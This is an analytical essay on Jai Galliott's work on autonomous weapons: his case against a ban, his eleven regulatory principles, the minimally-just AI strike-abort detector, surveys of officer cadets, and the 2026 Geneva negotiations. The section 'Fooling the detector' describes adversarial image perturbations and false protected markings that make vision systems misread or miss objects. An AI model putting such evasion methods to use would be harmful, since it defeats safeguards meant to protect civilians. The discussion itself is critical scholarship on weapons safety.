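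The first of its four parts is called "The Case for Lethal Autonomous Weapons", and no other part is devoted to the case against them. MacIntosh opens this part with a moral defence of weapons that people can fire and forget. He argues that rightful killing need not be under a human's direct control so long as it is "under the control of morality". One of his examples is a robot that villagers switch on to kill invaders who would otherwise subject them to great indignity.

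Later chapters are less favourable to the weapons. In the second part, on human values, Natalia Jevglevskaja and Rain Liivoja defend international arms control on humanitarian grounds. In the third, on the rationality of automatic action, Donovan Phillips looks at where automated authority departs from the principles for going to war. In the last part, Armin Krishnan compares autonomous weapons to biological ones because both might prove uncontrollable, and proposes enforced transparency as the solution.

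Galliott and Tim McFarland, the lawyer who had reviewed *Military Robots*, questioned in their chapter whether the demand for meaningful human control supports a case against killer robots. Galliott had already warned in 2016 that trying to set a threshold of control and ban whatever fell below it might distract states from regulating at home. The vagueness of "meaningful human control" makes a ban difficult, since an inspector would need a test that gives the same answer each time. States can still turn the idea into rules, for example by limiting how long a weapon may search and how large an area it may cover. The editors evidently thought the idea worth pursuing, since they called the book's last part "Developing Meaningful Human Control".

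### Four objections to a ban

In *Taming the Killer Robot* (2022), Jai Galliott, Massimiliano Cappuccio and Austin Wyatt finally described the regulation that Galliott had asked for in 2015. By 2022, Galliott and Wyatt worked for the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, and Cappuccio was a philosopher at UNSW. They first argued that a pre-emptive ban had four flaws.

The ethical flaw is that a ban delays weapons that could make war less cruel. They wrote that military AI can reduce civilian deaths by improving accuracy and keeping a record of what it did. The scientific flaw is that researchers cannot find out how far to trust autonomous systems if states forbid the research. Both objections depend on what a ban covers. Much of the science could have continued under the research exemption that Human Rights Watch favoured. Even if a weapon can be more accurate, armies might use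 that accuracy to attack more targets rather than to spare civilians.

Their political objection is that the campaign has delayed agreement on any rules. They found the definition of an autonomous weapon "disappointingly vague" and predicted that a ban would forbid either every autonomous technology or none. Much of the difference between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one is in the software, which inspectors could not check without close access. States might therefore build forbidden weapons secretly and pass them off as civilian technology.

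The governance flaw concerns motives. Galliott and his co-authors argued that contractors working for democratic states have strong reasons to drop untrustworthy weapons, but that people building them secretly for militias may not. They thought campaigners were wrong to assume that armed forces were unready or unwilling to restrain themselves.

American policy in 2026 makes that assumption look more reasonable. Hiebert recounts that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who had promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", ordered officials in January to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI. In February the Pentagon barred its contractors from doing business with Anthropic, which had refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic had shown the restraint that the 2022 paper counted on, but the Pentagon struck a deal with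 its rival OpenAI the same day. OpenAI did set its own limit by keeping its models off hardware in the field.

### Eleven principles in place of a ban

Galliott and colleagues modelled their principles on codes that technology companies had written for civilian AI, and on five principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. A military AI system, they proposed, should:

1. have the acceptance of society and political legitimacy;
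2. comply with national laws and standards;
3. work with allied forces' systems and be recognisable to them;
4. serve only a just conflict, and make decisions that people can examine and understand;
5. operate within a system of human control and accountability;
6. have certification that it is safe and secure;
7. reflect ethical values from the design stage;
8. avoid unjust bias, such as facial recognition that is unreliable for darker-skinned people;
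9. allow military personnel to flourish, without losing their skills or suffering moral injury;
10. limit damage to the environment and to cultural sites;
11. remain safe and controllable when it malfunctions.

Their example for the last principle was an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun that malfunctioned in 2007 and killed nine South African soldiers. They thought it more important to make a weapon fail safely, for instance by enabling it to shut itself down or isolate its firing unit, than to try to make it failure-proof. They also presented minimally-just AI, which only stops a weapon from striking protected people, objects or sites, as a design that could satisfy the principles.

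The fifth principle is the most contentious. It makes everyone involved in deploying and running a weapon accountable for their own work, "without necessarily calling for a human to be in or on the loop" when the weapon kills. The fourth principle requires people to have only an "indirect, asynchronous influence" on the weapon's decisions, but the armed force must keep records of its reliability, its past behaviour and the human input to it, including training data.

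If a drone with such records killed the families in the lorry, investigators could find out who had trained it, what tests it had passed and who had chosen the road. That would be an improvement on a weapon that keeps no records. But the records would help only after the deaths, which a person watching the road might have prevented. The prospect of an inquiry may make engineers and commanders more careful, but that is a much weaker form of control than the power to call off an attack. Galliott and his co-authors treated a system's unpredictable behaviour as a calculated risk for which makers and users are accountable "to some extent". With many people involved, each person's share of the responsibility could be small, so the old worry about a responsibility gap remains.

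This is also looser than the rule as Australians have generally understood it. A subcommittee wrote in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* that autonomous weapons generally need a human in or on the loop to make a decision to inflict harm.

### Certification and enforcement

Galliott and colleagues modelled the sixth principle on the regulation of civilian electronics, which inspectors test and certify under national and international law. They would prefer the United Nations or a similar body to impose the standards for military systems. Failing that, allied armed forces could agree on criteria among themselves.

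Their preferred route needs an agreement among rival powers and inspectors with access to classified software. Allies could act sooner, but their certificates would not restrict an enemy's weapons. Certification also has to keep up with changes in the product. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, raises the question of whether AI that recommends targets needs a new legal review each time its makers update or retrain it. The same question arises for a weapon that selects its own targets, because an update could change what it attacks.

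Galliott and his co-authors admitted that it is often unclear who has the authority to enforce such principles. They proposed that independent experts audit systems in secret and publish heavily redacted reports. To show that experts can have influence, they cited the bad publicity Google received when its AI ethics board collapsed. The board had lasted just over a week. Bad publicity may put less pressure on an army, which has no share price to protect and can classify embarrassing findings.

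They also admitted that their principles may be too vague to act on without more detailed guidelines. That weakens their complaint about the vagueness of a ban, since campaigners could add guidelines too. Certifiers would also need a definition of an autonomous weapon to know which products to test, and then they would have to decide what counts as social acceptance or unjust bias. Regulation does have an advantage with borderline weapons, because a regulator can test them and set conditions, and a mistake is less serious than it would be under a ban.

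### The forecast and the Geneva decision

In 2019 Galliott asked why anyone would put so much effort into a ban that was "never going to occur", when they could work with the people building the weapons. No global ban had come into force by December 2026, but support for binding rules of some kind was broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument and 76 willing to negotiate on the basis of the UN expert group's text. The 76 included a majority of the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

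Brazil and six other states proposed that the convention's review conference in November 2026 begin those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal failed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Most members backed a binding protocol by 2028, but the consensus rule allowed any member to block it. By 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" but left open whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other phrase had been removed.

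The members therefore agreed to draw up rules within two years without deciding whether they would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it more pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

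Galliott's forecast has held so far, but the same opposition has blocked binding regulation. The expert group's text follows what the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil read out for 42 countries, calls a "two-tier" approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the design and use of others. The UN Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty on the same lines, according to a United Nations draft resolution. So the states that defeated binding rules in Geneva defeated the restrictions as well as the prohibitions. Galliott can reply that working with engineers does not require a treaty. Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate outside the convention, as states did for landmines, though such a treaty would not bind the powers that stay out.

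Galliott has also moved closer to the treaty's supporters than the labels "ban" and "regulate" suggest. In 2016 he worried that humanitarian concerns were pushing the UN talks toward new international regulation that could hold back useful weapons. By 2022 he and his co-authors wanted autonomous weapons to be "internationally regulated by legal and ethical standards". They rejected an unconditional ban on the whole class, but a weapon that nobody can understand or shut down would fail their principles, so states would be prohibiting it if they made those principles binding.

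### Australia's position

Australian governments have stayed closer to what Galliott wrote in 2015 and 2016. At the 2016 expert meeting, Australia's delegation reaffirmed its commitment to legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36. In 2023, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), Australia told the UN General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding instrument. It instead supported a voluntary American declaration on military AI.

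Australia supports the Geneva process. In May 2025 the Permanent Mission of Australia (2025) spoke for 21 countries that found the expert group's progress promising. But that September, Australia was not among the 42 countries that declared themselves ready to negotiate. SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025), a campaigners' briefing, criticises the defence department, and the arms companies and universities working on autonomy, for lacking policies that set clear limits on it.

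The department's AI policy, issued in March 2026, requires military AI to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have controls proportionate to the risk. The writer on The Cove supports the policy but finds a gap in it. He imagines an Australian commander with ninety seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. A human is in the loop, but no published Australian doctrine sets the standard the commander must meet.

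## Ethical limits inside weapons and the views of future officers: work from 2018 to 2021

While diplomats argued over a treaty, Galliott looked for a safeguard that engineers could add to weapons already in service. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) proposed software that would stop a weapon from hitting a hospital even if a human had ordered the strike. Jason Scholz headed the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, a research body that was backed by the Australian government and soon afterwards funded much of Galliott's work.

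### Minimally-just and maximally-just AI

Under the proposal, called minimally-just AI (MinAI), humans choose a target in the usual way and pass it to the weapon. The weapon then searches the area it is about to hit for anything the humans did not expect, such as a red cross, a site on a stored list of hospitals and schools, or people surrendering. If it finds something, it aborts the strike and logs the event for later review; otherwise the strike goes ahead.

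Galliott and Scholz admitted that some of these checks are harder than others. A red cross on a white roof is a simple shape, but surrender has to be inferred from behaviour, and a man with raised arms may be surrendering or waving to a friend. They suggested that people could also signal surrender with electronic beacons.

They contrasted MinAI with maximally-just AI, or MaxAI, which reasons about everything that is ethically permitted before it uses force. Their main example was the "ethical governor" designed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. In Arkin's design, the robot's tactical software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, both written in formal logic. The governor has to judge proportionality as well as look for protected objects.

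If an ammunition lorry were parked beside a block of flats, MaxAI would have to estimate how many people were at home and judge whether destroying the ammunition was worth the danger to them. MinAI would check for protected signs, listed sites and people surrendering, find none, and allow the strike.

Galliott and Scholz thought MinAI was a moral duty and MaxAI was optional and possibly unethical, because complex moral reasoning gives a machine more ways to make a fatal mistake. They also argued that AI in 2018 did badly outside controlled settings and could not explain its reasoning. AI has improved greatly since then, so the risk of error is now the better argument. But MinAI can also lead to deaths, because it may abort a strike that soldiers under fire need, and a missile aborted in flight may hit people where it lands.

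### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose commanders order 1,000 strikes and an unexpected protected object is present in 10 of them. The detector catches 90 per cent of these objects, so it stops 9 of the 10 strikes. It also wrongly aborts 2 per cent of the other 990, or about 20 lawful strikes. About two in three of the 29 strikes it stops are false alarms, and one strike still hits a protected object.

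That trade-off may be worthwhile if someone can check the picture and order the strike again. It looks worse when human mistakes are rarer. With one protected object in 1,000 strikes, the detector would still abort about 20 lawful strikes to prevent, on average, slightly less than one strike on a protected object. A commander who saw almost nothing but false alarms might switch the detector off.

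A single figure of 90 per cent also does not show how performance varies with conditions. A detector that finds nearly every red cross on a clear day may miss most of them through smoke. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of autonomous weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, and supporters of MinAI could make the same mistake.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) cites a real case of human error, the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. The hospital had reported its location and was on the no-strike list, but the attackers mistook it for a military target. A weapon that checked its target against that list might have aborted the attack.

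### Legal reviews and shared data

Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons. According to the official commentary of 1987, the requirement also covers existing weapons if a state modifies them in a way that alters their function. Adding MinAI to a missile would therefore require a review, even though MinAI's only purpose is to prevent unlawful harm. Galliott and Scholz noted that reviewers usually test a weapon's technical performance and assume that humans will decide how to use it. With MinAI, they would also have to test some of those decisions.

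The two men also hoped that these reviews could spread the technology by making the ability to recognise protected objects a recommended standard. Article 36 offers limited help because it requires states to determine whether international law prohibits a weapon, not whether a safer one is possible, so a guided bomb without a detector can pass. Once an armed force owned bombs with detectors, though, its duty to take feasible precautions might require it to use them. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence*, describe a commitment to review all new weapons, but many states carry out no such reviews.

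Galliott and Scholz wanted governments to share the code and the training images. Sharing them would let poorer states afford the technology, let outsiders look for its weaknesses, and put moral pressure on arms companies that ignored it.

### Fooling the detector

An enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz replied that this is already illegal, and that armed forces could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Once humans know that a sign is false, they can set the weapon not to abort when it detects that sign. This is a sensible answer to cheating, but it weakens the safeguard, because a commander who wrongly believes that a real hospital is a disguised barracks can also override the detector. Devitt and colleagues note that fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan used ambulances as bombs, which gives commanders a reason to distrust real ones.

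Someone could also alter an image so that people see nothing odd but the software misreads it. In experiments from 2017 and 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues marked stop signs with what looked like ordinary wear, and a classifier read every one as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. A second team replied that a classifier only labels pictures that have already been cropped. When they tested the altered signs on detectors, which have to find the sign in a whole scene, the detectors recognised them every time. Galliott and Scholz relied on this reply and found it hard to imagine a trick that would defeat a detector at every angle and in every light.

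But an attack can be useful without working everywhere. Later in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs so that a widely used detector missed them in more than 85 per cent of video frames indoors and well over half outdoors. An army could use a similar method to paint its lorries so that a missile would detect a red cross that a human observer would not see. Shared code would help, because the army could test patterns on its own copy. Devitt and colleagues, including Scholz, advise developers to consider when to withhold code for fear of misuse.

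Galliott and Scholz also argued that if the target damages the weapon's sensors in self-defence, it is not behaving like a humanitarian site, so the detector is no longer needed. This argument works for a lone target but not for a crowded road, where an army that jams every incoming missile may also stop those missiles from detecting an ambulance in the same convoy.

### Complacency

Operators may take less care if they think the weapon will catch their mistakes. In *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, Galliott and Scholz (2020) listed complacency as a possible consequence of MinAI. Their guidelines hold commanders, developers and defence departments accountable, and cover recording any transfer of responsibility.

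In the worked example, the weapon would hit 10 protected objects without MinAI and one with it. If operators grew so careless that mistaken orders rose from 10 to 100, the detector would miss 10 of them, and the weapon would hit as many protected objects as it did without MinAI.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues studied a related technology in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. In their simulated battlefield experiments, run in 2024, people chose whether to shoot, with or without AI labelling the objects on their screens. In simple scenes, the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. This is only mildly reassuring about MinAI, which would act after the human decision. The experiments did not test whether people become less careful when they expect a second check, as MinAI's users might.

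### Does MinAI count against a ban?

Galliott and Scholz presented MinAI as a reason not to ban AI in weapons, and thought campaigners seemed to want a ban on all such uses. A letter to Australia's prime minister in November 2017 gave them some grounds for thinking so, since it called for a stand "against weaponizing AI". But Walsh, who led the letter, and the 121 other signatories were asking for action against weapons that remove meaningful human control.

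A guided bomb with MinAI is not an autonomous weapon, because humans choose the target and the software can only call off the attack. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. Under such a treaty, armed forces could still fit MinAI to every bomb and missile whose target a human had chosen. The MinAI proposal is therefore an argument against a ban only if the ban also covers the research or software behind MinAI.

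MinAI does too little to answer the campaigners' objections to weapons that choose their own targets. A drone with MinAI would still attack the lorry full of fleeing families, because the lorry carries no red cross and nobody in it is surrendering. To spare them, the drone would need to distinguish civilians from soldiers and judge proportionality, which is the kind of reasoning that Galliott and Scholz left to MaxAI. MinAI is therefore a good candidate for a rule for all guided weapons, and a campaigner for a ban could support that rule.

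### The Defence-funded programme

On 1 March 2019, Galliott and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, launched a five-year, A$9 million programme on the ethics and law of autonomous military systems. The University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) called it the world's biggest investment in the social side of military robotics. Most of the money came through Scholz's centre, and the two universities contributed A$3.5 million, according to Computerworld.

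Galliott wanted ethicists and lawyers to work with programmers during a system's design. One question was how a tank's screen should mark a possible target. A green box might encourage a soldier to fire without thinking, while a percentage score might make it easier to see how uncertain the identification was. The researchers also planned to explore AI that would recognise ambulances and hospitals and alert soldiers.

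Mary Wareham, of Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the programme "doomed". She said it implied that engineers could program ethics and the laws of war into machines, which many AI experts thought would never be possible. Walsh was "severely disappointed" that his own university was spending money on this part of the problem. He warned that autonomous weapons would carry out any order, including one to kill all children. Galliott dismissed the critics as a small group of "absolute pacifist peaceniks" and said it was more useful, and sometimes braver, to get involved.

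Wareham's objection is strong against MaxAI but weaker against MinAI, since a machine does not have to understand the laws of war to recognise a red cross. MinAI might even block a few of the orders that worried Walsh, but only if the weapon's owner had installed it and left it switched on, which a terrorist would not do. In his reply, Galliott addressed his critics' motives but answered neither argument.

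UNSW's A$4 million contract for the ethics half of the programme ended on 12 February 2021, three years early. The Canberra Times' *Killer robots spark row between uni, Defence over academic freedom* reported that researchers had objected to what they saw as attempts to control their work. One unnamed person said the contract was cut after a formal complaint about academic freedom. UNSW and the defence department both said the university and the centre had ended it by mutual agreement. The newspaper also mentioned personality clashes and friction over a survey of officer cadets, so the cause remains uncertain.

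The legal half continued until June 2024. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* lists the publications of Liivoja's group, including work on how much human intervention an autonomous attack requires and whether manufacturers should be strictly liable for harm. The group also held expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 on improving legal reviews of autonomous weapons. The spread of MinAI was supposed to depend on such reviews.

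UNSW's Canberra campus later returned to the subject without Galliott in charge. In January 2025, it was announced that Deane-Peter Baker would lead research into how to measure whether autonomous weapons are ethically ready for use, under a contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (UNSW, 2025).

### Galliott and Defence's ethics report

Devitt and colleagues wrote *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* after a workshop in Canberra in mid-2019, which 104 people from 45 organisations attended. Galliott spoke at the workshop and helped facilitate it. He is not listed as an author of the report or a contributor to it, but the report cites his work with Scholz, who was one of its authors, when it mentions MinAI.

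Computerworld credited Galliott's programme with prompting the workshop, but according to the report, the air force's innovation unit, Plan Jericho, began planning the workshop in 2018, before the programme started. There is therefore little reason to attribute the report to Galliott, though he influenced part of it.

The report gives developers a checklist and a table of ethical risks. For riskier projects, it proposes that contractors write a legal and ethical plan, which officials could use in an Article 36 review. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released it on 16 February, four days after Galliott's contract ended. The report records the participants' views and is not official policy.

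### What the cadets were willing to do

In early 2019, Galliott's group surveyed more than 800 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, believed it was the largest survey of serving military personnel on autonomous weapons. Almost all the trainees were aged 18 to 24, and about a quarter were women. Of the trainees, 45 per cent were from the army, 33 per cent from the air force and 22 per cent from the navy.

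The researchers asked whether the trainees would deploy in a team with potentially lethal robots at four levels of autonomy, which Galliott and Wyatt (2021), in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, set out. The robots:

1. need a human operator to control every function;
2. are under human control but can perform some preprogrammed functions independently;
3. use preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force in set areas, without direct human oversight;
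4. imitate human-level decision making, create and complete their own tasks in any environment without human input, and learn from their mistakes.

At the first level, 3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy, and at the second, about 6 per cent were. At the third, 51.7 per cent were willing or somewhat willing, and roughly one in six was unsure.

Galliott and Wyatt wrote that a majority would refuse to deploy at the fourth level, and The Canberra Times repeated this. But their figures for refusal are 41.9 per cent in the navy, 48.2 in the army and 50 in the air force, or about 47 per cent overall when weighted by the size of each service. Elsewhere, they counted "unsure" army cadets as expressing discomfort with the third level. Doing the same at the fourth would probably produce a majority, but a cadet who is unsure has not refused. The safest reading is that nearly half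 would refuse and only 13.2 per cent were plainly willing.

Galliott and Wyatt treated the third level as semi-autonomous and only the fourth as a lethal autonomous weapon. Yet a third-level robot, which decides how to use force within a set area without direct oversight, is close to the drones at Bakhmut, whose operators chose the area and let AI choose the targets. Many rejected the fourth level, but it describes something nearer to an artificial soldier, which no army had. The slim majority who accepted the third level may therefore have accepted what many diplomats would call an autonomous weapon.

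### Risks, benefits and the enemy

The trainees also rated ten possible benefits and thirteen risks by how much they affected their willingness to deploy. Between 83 and 89 per cent called it important to reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians. Fewer than 12 per cent gave similar weight to sparing enemy combatants. Only 26.5 per cent considered lower costs important, although these are a common selling point for military robots.

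Among the risks, over 86 per cent of respondents gave high importance to targeting accuracy and 83 per cent to safety. More respondents worried about loss of human control (75.5 per cent) than about unclear accountability (59.4 per cent).

The figure for enemy combatants alarmed Galliott and Wyatt, who recommended more ethics training. The figure is directly relevant to MinAI, which is meant to protect enemies who surrender. Officers who care little about that benefit may have little patience with false alarms. However, the question was about willingness to deploy, so a cadet could give the benefit a low score and still accept a strict duty to spare people who surrender.

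Galliott and Wyatt also wanted training to make cadets more comfortable with robots. Such training makes sense for fears that come from films, but cadets who worry about accuracy have good reason to hesitate until they see evidence that the weapon is accurate. In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka used the same survey to argue that cadets were open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". The three researchers also warned against uncritical faith in technology and the loss of moral skills.

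It is difficult to compare these results with other surveys because the questions differ. In a 2019 poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 59 per cent of Australians opposed autonomous weapons, but the question was about the weapons in general, not about serving beside them. Wording can also change the answers. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that opposition fell from 48 to 27 per cent when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

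Later researchers tried other methods. *Autonomins baksida*, a Swedish student thesis, presented future officers with two fictional attacks and asked how autonomy affected whether the attacks were ethically defensible. This separates the ethics of an attack from a soldier's own safety, which Galliott's main question combined. Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) consulted 1,980 members of the Australian public about a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs. Participants had a limited budget for design features, so they had to choose among them, whereas Galliott's cadets could call every benefit important.

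### Responsibility and design

Cadets in the 2021 follow-up considered who should be responsible if a robot at the third level made an error while working in its set area and according to the manufacturer's instructions. This is close to the hard case in the debate over the responsibility gap, because the operator has done nothing obviously wrong. The cadets had to rank seven candidates from "most responsible" to "somewhat responsible". A cadet who agreed with Sparrow that nobody was responsible could not say so, so the ranking cannot show whether future officers believe in the gap.

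In another paper, Galliott and Wyatt looked at which design features would make cadets trust an autonomous weapon. They asked about features such as a description of the robot's planned actions, its level of confidence, and a way to confirm that it had interpreted a command correctly. Ease of use mattered less to the cadets than reliable, transparent decisions and a real ability to monitor the system.

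These findings do not fit well with the principles that Galliott and Wyatt published with Cappuccio in 2022. Those principles do not require a human in or on the loop when a weapon kills, but a description of the robot's next action is most useful to an officer who is watching the robot and can still stop it.
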